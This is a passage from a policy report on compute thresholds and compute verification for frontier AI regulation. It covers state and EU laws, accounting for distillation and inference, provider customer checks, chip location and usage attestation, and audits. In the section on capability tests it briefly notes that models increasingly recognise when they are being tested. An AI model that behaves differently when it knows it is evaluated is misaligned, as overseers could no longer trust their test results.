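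The fines in both states are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes' income, while the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's attorney general can seek fines only from large developers, according to the same firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and California's fines also apply only to large developers. So a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any revenue would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these provisions if it didn't.

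The state laws also face federal pressure from an executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The states have carried on anyway. New York opened its registration website in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up an enforcement team. An Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

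In the EU, developers had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

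The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is very few, given that a company can cross the threshold with $19 million of rented chips. The staff will have to choose a handful of models to examine closely, so the Commission has a good reason to raise the threshold or excuse models that are clearly behind the frontier.

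Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that they have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If so, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 would take a sixteenth as much three years later, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, would therefore need to keep lowering the threshold, while one that wants to watch only the leading models would need to keep raising it, because those models use more compute every year.

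The Commission can make either change fairly quickly. The American thresholds will probably last longer than they should, since legislators have to amend them.

### What belongs in the count

The formula covers one training run, but developers also use compute to produce training data, test designs and improve the model afterwards. Deciding which of these uses to count can change the total more than any error in the estimate.

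Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text, adds them to 4 trillion tokens from other sources, and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on all 5 trillion. Training a small model on a larger model's output is a form of distillation. Running a model takes only the first two operations per weight and token, so writing the synthetic text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

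| What the count includes | Training compute of the small model |
| --- | --- |
| Its own training run | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The run and the synthetic data | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The run, the data and the training of the large model | 37.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the last count puts the small model above the EU threshold. The AI Act's explanatory text mentions including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not the larger model's own training. New York's original bill separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, a figure given in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers removed that clause when they adopted California's definition, which was a mistake because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to copy a powerful model's abilities.

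*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, recommends the broadest of the three counts when the same developer pays for all the work. It uses DeepSeek's V3 as a warning. DeepSeek put the direct cost of developing V3 at under $6 million, but that figure left out the model from which V3 learned. The paper's seven principles are:

1. Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions and the training of teacher models.
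2. Leave out free, openly available models and data from other developers.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

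The second principle makes the count practical, since nobody can trace the compute behind everything on the internet. It also creates a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining compute. Casper and his co-authors suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

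The exemption for safety work seems hardly worth the disputes it would cause. A small filter with 1 billion parameters could check all 15 trillion tokens of training data for illegal material using 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute for the main run. Developers would rarely skip such work to stay below a threshold, but they might well label other training as safety work if the law let them subtract safety work from their total.

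Separate thresholds for cost and compute are more useful than a single threshold. Synthetic text is cheap but takes a lot of compute to generate, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. A developer that switched between the two kinds of text to avoid one threshold would therefore get closer to the other threshold.

**Fine-tuning.** Further training can add abilities to a finished model, and another company often does it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed leaving this stage out of the compute count. At the time, it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14%. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that work. The EU and California both count training after the main run, which now looks like the better choice.

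The EU also has to decide when a modified model counts as new. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $23 million of rented H100s. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $6 million.

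Almost all fine-tuning uses less compute than this, including fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The rule therefore assigns the paperwork for very large modifications but does little about dangerous small ones.

**Combined models.** A developer can merge the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The result crosses the EU threshold only if a regulator adds the two figures. A developer can also sell a service that sends each question to one of ten specialised models, each below the threshold. Counting compute by project would cover the merged model and perhaps the service. Casper and his co-authors also suggest regulating developers or families of models when several models are nearly identical, but they leave the details to others.

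### Gains after training

None of the thresholds count the compute used for inference, which is running a model once it is trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them addresses inference. Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it, so inference uses more compute than training did once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

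More important for a threshold, extra inference can make the same model more capable. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or make many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but real cases point the same way.

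Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains". Inference gain comes from using more compute to answer a question. Systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools or a program that coordinates several copies. Asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's secret data on software flaws.

A model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini when it used a new way of combining its attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google's Big Sleep system, which gives a language model tools such as a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

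The test results probably overstate how far inference can replace training in general. Repeated attempts work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check which answer is right, and help less where answers are hard to check. But it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer network has succeeded, so the gains may be largest in one of the areas that worry regulators most.

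Most of the people behind this work are at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators paid less attention to its models. But they want to add other kinds of oversight to the existing rules, including rules for AI companies as a whole. They also suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do at its best.

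In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that new laws relied on initial training runs (pretraining) continuing to grow, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. The warning held up well for a while. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. But pretraining then started to improve again, at least at OpenAI, so a threshold based on it is still useful.

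### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do measure its danger more directly than compute does. For example, a regulator could give a model a set of hacking tasks and impose stricter duties if it completed most of them.

But nobody can run such a test before training, and a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Developers can estimate compute before training, and a model can't change the number of operations that went into training it. The two measures work best in sequence, with regulators using compute to choose which models to test and the results to decide what happens next. The EU's law already works roughly like this.

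### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure across companies:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 means a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, a probability of about 50%.

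His proposal goes further than a reporting threshold. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. A law could also use the same measurements only to trigger duties.

A threshold based on perplexity would have one large advantage over one based on compute, because it would go out of date more slowly. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, the perplexity score doesn't change.

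Comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 988. If another model predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 1,950 tokens, its score is 988 ÷ 1,950, or about 0.51. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

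A more basic problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Yet models got much better during those three years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

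Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss, essentially the same measure, an excellent research tool, but stressed that it ignores reinforcement learning and argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns: that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

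These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone. They matter less if perplexity only triggers duties, because a company has less reason to distort its training to avoid a safety report than to avoid a halt. A law could apply when a model crosses either a compute threshold or a perplexity threshold, which would catch models that become highly capable with unusually little compute. It would still miss a model like o3, whose improvement came after pretraining.

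### Triggers based on the company

A law can avoid many of these accounting problems by regulating companies instead of individual models. If a company qualifies, its duties could cover everything it develops, including distilled models, combined services and systems that rely on heavy inference.

California and New York do this only in part, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer is building. New York's earlier bill used spending instead, defining a company as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such training.

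Spending is the better test because it would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, and invoices are easy to audit. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys enough H100 time for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. A trigger based on yearly spending on all AI development, whether or not the company had trained a frontier model, would also cover a company that focused its spending on reinforcement learning or many medium-sized models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, so at least one developer can already report this kind of information.

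A spending threshold would have to exclude ordinary cloud bills, or it would cover banks and retailers that use AI without developing it. Companies might then label development spending as customer service to stay below the threshold. An inspector who knew that a company spends $1 billion a year on AI development also wouldn't know which of its models to test first, so a regulator would still want the compute figure for each model.

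## Checking who uses compute, where and for what

A compute threshold is hard to enforce if the regulator must rely on the developer's own report of how much compute it used. If the developer rents its chips, the company that owns the data centre also has a record of the amount. The chips themselves and outside auditors could provide further evidence.

### Four roles for compute providers

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers could do similar work for AI regulators. They propose four roles:

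- As securers, providers protect buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a model's weights. Heim and colleagues think that good current practice stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers who work for a government.
- As record keepers, they store who rented which chips and when, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the chips are doing what the customer declared.
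- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Providers would normally keep the records and hand them over only when the law required it, but a government could ask for a report on every very large training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies its government before training and the provider releases the chips only after verifying the notice. The Board considers this technically feasible.

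The scheme works less well when the developer and the provider are the same company, as when Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, but a company that checks itself has a reason to be lenient.

### What a provider can learn from its own records

Providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it to send bills and repair machines. The table follows Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers.

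| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details | Name, bank details, internet address | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes |
| Readings from the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from each chip | How busy the arithmetic units and memory are | Some do |
| Content | Code, training data | No |

The billing data alone set an upper limit on how much compute a customer used. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed, the chips could perform 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold in California and New York, so the bill can't rule out a run that crosses it. If readings from the chips show they averaged 40% of full speed, the total falls to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold.

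Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, since a calculation using the chip's 16-bit peak speed gives about 38,000. A provider that screened only for customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could reach 10^26 FLOP in that time.

Providers also need to monitor how fast each customer uses compute. If a developer moves a training run from one provider to another, no single provider sees the total compute used, but each can see that the developer is using an unusually large cluster.

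Working out what the chips are doing is harder. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Activity during inference depends more on when users send questions. A provider can train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, to recognise these patterns.

In research that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs based on ten kinds of model. That may still not be accurate enough for automatic reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both groups would catch 19 of the undeclared runs but also flag 99 other jobs, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers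 compare the results with what customers declared and follow up doubtful cases. They also warn that jobs in real data centres may be harder to classify, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware.

Newer work has made the readings easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses physical readings that Nvidia chips always make available, so the check doesn't slow the chip down. A system called WAVE can tell types of inference apart with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it uses detailed counters that add 12 to 53 times the original running time, which is too much for any provider to leave them switched on.

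A regulator that doesn't trust a chip's own readings could measure the chip's electricity supply from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) looks for a dip in the current when a training program updates the model's weights. A single dip can be visible even when the chip runs inference before and after it. The paper also tests four kinds of disguised training.

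The researchers set the alarm level so that none of their 170 ordinary inference recordings and 250 recordings of non-AI work would count as training under this test, but false alarms could still happen. Even if the method made no mistakes on 420 new recordings, the real error rate could be as high as about 0.7%. Performance on the 17 models in the study is also only a rough guide to performance on a cluster with 100,000 chips.

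None of these methods can tell a regulator whether a job is dangerous.

### A know-your-customer check, step by step

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt the identity checks that banks use. They would apply the checks only to customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model. Suppose the law sets that level at 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up asks for 5,000 H100s for six months. At 40% of peak speed, this is enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider starts a check:

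1. It asks for the start-up's registered name and address, proof of incorporation, tax number and a list of directors.
2. It identifies the people who own or control the start-up. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, this includes anyone with at least 25% of the ownership or substantial control. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half the start-up has an indirect stake of 30%, so the provider needs that person's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
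3. It compares the answers with government registries and looks for the company and its owners on sanctions and export blacklists.
4. It asks in general terms what the start-up will use the chips for and whether it will rent any of them to others.
5. It monitors use at a high level. If the start-up said it would run a finished model but the chips appear to be training a new one, the provider asks why.
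6. It reports the start-up to the government if it fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed.
7. It keeps a record of its decision, including any refusal.

Most of this is routine for an honest company, which has already given its bank similar documents. Ownership is the hardest part to check. The US Treasury planned to collect the names of companies' owners in a central register, but in March 2025 it exempted domestic companies. To check who owns an American start-up, a provider may therefore have to rely on documents from the start-up itself or pay an investigator.

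The banking precedent shows that such rules need enforcement. American regulators did little to enforce reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers split their payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime. A compute customer could similarly spread one project across several providers, who would need to share information to notice. Egan and Heim want the government to explain how providers can share it without breaking competition law.

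Banking also shows how expensive checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but they expected the burden on compute providers to be low because only a handful of customers could afford the estimated $50 million to train a model like GPT-4. That is less certain now, because a customer can reach 10^25 FLOP for about $19 million and smaller cloud companies have bought large numbers of chips. A threshold of 10^26 would keep the scheme closer to the size they expected.

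### The American proposal and what replaced it

The US government nearly adopted a broader version. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers, however small, and report those who trained large AI models with worrying cyber abilities. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented the rule as a defence against foreign hackers and other misuse of American cloud services.

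Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* lists what would have counted as a violation, including failing to set up an identification programme, certify it or tell the Commerce Department about such a training run. Providers could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The Commerce Secretary could have exempted some providers and placed special conditions on customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

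The proposal was based on a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the proposal as not enacted.

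The rule had faults. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop hackers but would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. The rule also left out domestic customers, who could just as easily develop a dangerous model.

The export rule of November 2026 now requires due diligence in a different way. A chip sale can need a licence if the data centre will serve Chinese-owned companies on a large scale, so a careful seller has to ask who the data centre's customers are. The data centre's operator has to know where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The operator also has to add up the computing power provided to Chinese-owned customers, since the threshold appears to apply to their combined total. Three such customers with 300 H100s each would have 14.2 million TPP together,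 above the limit of 12 million.

The rule still applies to chips after their first sale, so the data centre needs to repeat these checks when its customers change. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping chips for Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest.

These duties are narrower than the ones Egan and Heim proposed. They are meant to find customers linked to certain countries, and they depend on how much capacity those customers can use, whether or not they train a model with it. Recommender systems are exempt, though, and providers will probably need to classify workloads in some way to apply that exemption. An American developer with no such links can rent 100,000 chips without any of these checks.

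### Evidence from the chip

Provider checks don't help much if the provider is dishonest or doesn't know where its former chips have gone. Hardware could supply some of the missing evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. Billing records and physical inspections are already usable, while most methods that depend on the chip are less ready.

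| Method | What it would show or do | Ansari's rating | Cost or delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location from signal delay | Show that a chip is within some distance of a known server | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years |
| Signed record of a job | Show that a chip ran certain code | Needs research | Has to work across thousands of chips |
| Signed count of operations | Show how much work a chip did | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
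| Expiring licence | Slow or stop a chip without permission to run | Needs research | Probably years, since new chips must replace old ones |
| Networking limit in the chip | Keep chips from forming a large cluster | Speculative | Nobody has worked out a suitable limit |

### Where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

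greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds.

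The real distance is normally much shorter than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow network raises the limit, which makes the result less useful, but it can't make a distant chip look close. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km from the server. Hong Kong is within that range, so the owner might have to provide other evidence. Replies to servers in several places narrow the area.

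The method works best for telling distant countries apart. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are so close that the difference in delay could disappear in ordinary network noise. The method is also of little use for chips that the US government has allowed into China, because a chip moved from an approved company to a military laboratory across town will respond almost as quickly as before. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet. If a chip doesn't respond, it may be in the wrong country, but it may also be broken or switched off.

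The method is cheap, however. Ansari cites an estimate by researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of under $1 million for several dozen servers. Nvidia alone should produce about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, so the cost would be under 20 cents per accelerator. The H100 already has the security hardware that the method needs.

**The Chip Security Act** would let the Commerce Department choose how to verify where exported chips are, whether through signals from the chip, inspections, company statements or other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By mid-November, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

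The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

Nvidia's products support Foster's account. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that could show which country its chips were in, partly by measuring signal delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. Voluntary software can help honest data centre operators keep track of their equipment, but smugglers have no reason to install it. The check would catch smugglers only if it were compulsory and somebody investigated chips that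 stopped responding.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the committee's text for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and for requiring "periodic" inspections without saying they must be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

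**China's objections.** In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have them. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since a government that can demand a chip's location might later demand a way to disable it. But the two functions are technically separate, and a buyer could ask for the location software's code to confirm that it does nothing else.

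### Signed usage records

A chip could also sign a statement about its work with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody had changed it. For example, a chip might report that it performed 10^21 FLOP in October. A regulator could then add up the reports from a whole data centre without seeing any code or data.

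The signature doesn't guarantee that the count was right. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the chip, where it could monitor everything that goes in and out. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

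A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, can show that a chip ran a particular program, such as a safety test, while keeping the code and data hidden from the data centre's owner. When Ansari wrote, Nvidia's version couldn't yet cover work spread over many chips. Nvidia had announced in January 2026 that its new Vera Rubin racks would protect all 72 of their chips together, but a large training run uses more than a thousand times as many.

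Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every record. Under a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would regularly save a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights during training. An inspector could pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show that the fingerprints match the training it declared. If each check is reliable, the chance of finding at least one chip that took part in a secret run is:

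chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips involved)^(number checked)

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips took part, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A team of inspectors could handle that many. But Shavit accepts that researchers still have to develop secure and efficient ways to compare the fingerprints with the declared training.

Experts disagree about how long hardware checks between rival states will take. Estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also suggests attaching sealed power meters and network monitors to existing machines, which could be ready sooner but would reveal less about what the machines are being used for.

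### Limits that the chip enforces

A chip could limit how much computing it does instead of reporting it. It would need a digital licence with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. An H100 running at 40% of peak speed would use up an allowance of 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days. The owner would then need a new licence. Without one, the chip might slow to 1% of its normal speed, as in a scheme RAND has described.

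The circuits needn't take up much space. One design that Ansari reviews places 10,000 small security blocks, each with up to 40,000 transistors, around the chip. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

A licence for each chip also doesn't directly control large training runs, because it limits the computation on each chip rather than the total across chips. A developer with 100,000 chips, each licensed for 10^21 FLOP, has enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could restrict the connections between chips to keep them from working together, but developers are learning to train with much less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.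 Limits on networking could therefore fail to stop the training that worries regulators, and they could also burden legitimate scientific computing.

### Chips outside the system

Most of these checks don't work on a secret data centre because nobody knows to apply them there. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on chips already under monitoring.

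Tracking new chips looks achievable while one company makes almost all of them, but finding old ones is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known Chinese companies or smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million may be unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use over 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a supermarket or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner trying to hide a site could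 make it harder to find.

The detection limit is high compared with the legal thresholds. Ten thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, and 1,000 could reach the EU's 10^25 in the same time. Satellites therefore can't reliably find every site that could train a model covered by these laws. Finding the others depends on sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers, and satellites will miss more sites as chips get faster.

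### Outside auditors

For companies that own their chips, an outside audit is the closest substitute for a check by an independent provider. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

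An auditor could compare a developer's claims with several sets of records. Suppose a company reports that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its bills show 50 million H100-hours for the project. At 40% of peak speed, those hours would supply about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference might come from failed experiments, a lower average speed or a training stage the company left out. The auditor could ask for evidence of the cause.

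Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies will also choose and presumably pay the auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that weakened credit ratings before 2008. The list doesn't include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, whose records would help an auditor confirm what OpenAI and Anthropic report.

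Audits could still improve matters quickly, because they need no new hardware. Their value depends mostly on access. An auditor who reads only what the company prepares can find inconsistencies but will probably miss a project that the company leaves out. Ansari cites a proposal for four levels of AI audit, the strictest of which would include short-notice inspections and tests designed to detect deception. According to the proposal, this level isn't yet feasible, so the Accord's auditors will probably have to use a less strict one.

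### Privacy, security and business

Customers have reason to worry about how much a provider can learn without reading their data. A rival can infer when a new model is coming from the timing and size of a training run, and Google and Microsoft rent chips to developers that compete with them. Providers already have this information in their billing records, so the greater danger is collecting it in one place or sharing it between providers, which would give thieves a better target. Providers could reduce the risk by sharing only a customer's identity and approximate total computing use.

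Personal privacy is a weaker objection to a scheme with a high threshold, because most of the information would be about large companies. The objection was much stronger against the 2024 proposal, which would have covered individuals renting a single machine. Limits on what governments may do with the data matter in both cases.

The security objection is stronger for a remote off-switch than for a location check, which adds a small program that responds to a query. An off-switch adds a way to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks may rely on, and anyone who stole the keys could use it. Supporters have suggested requiring several governments to approve a shutdown together, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

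Nobody can make hardware completely secure against an owner who has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that this isn't necessary. For companies, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. Governments have better laboratories, but even they would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A flaw introduced at the factory would be worse, since it could affect every chip of that type.

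Chipmakers also fear losing foreign customers, who may not want American equipment that sends information to the US government. They would probably lose few sales while buyers wait a year for chips and have few alternatives, but they would lose more if Huawei or another supplier could offer enough good chips without tracking. Location checks are cheap and could start soon, so the United States has little to gain from waiting. Off-switches would give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere, and the technology isn't ready.

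## Procedural limits on the governments that control compute

A government that can trace chips, read customer records and refuse licences has a lot of power over anyone who needs compute. Sastry and colleagues see many good uses for that power, but they warn that companies may capture the agencies that hold it and that governments may use it to suppress dissent.

An official could approve one company's licence in a week and leave its rival waiting for months. A ministry could cut off a laboratory whose research embarrassed it, or go through compute providers' customer records to see which newspapers and opposition parties rent chips. Officials can also do harm by leaving a limit unchanged while better software lets developers do more within it every year.

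Officials could use chip licences to punish companies that criticise the government, and a recent American dispute over military contracts shows that this worry is realistic. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, after finding that the department had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

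### Limits on what officials may do and how they do it

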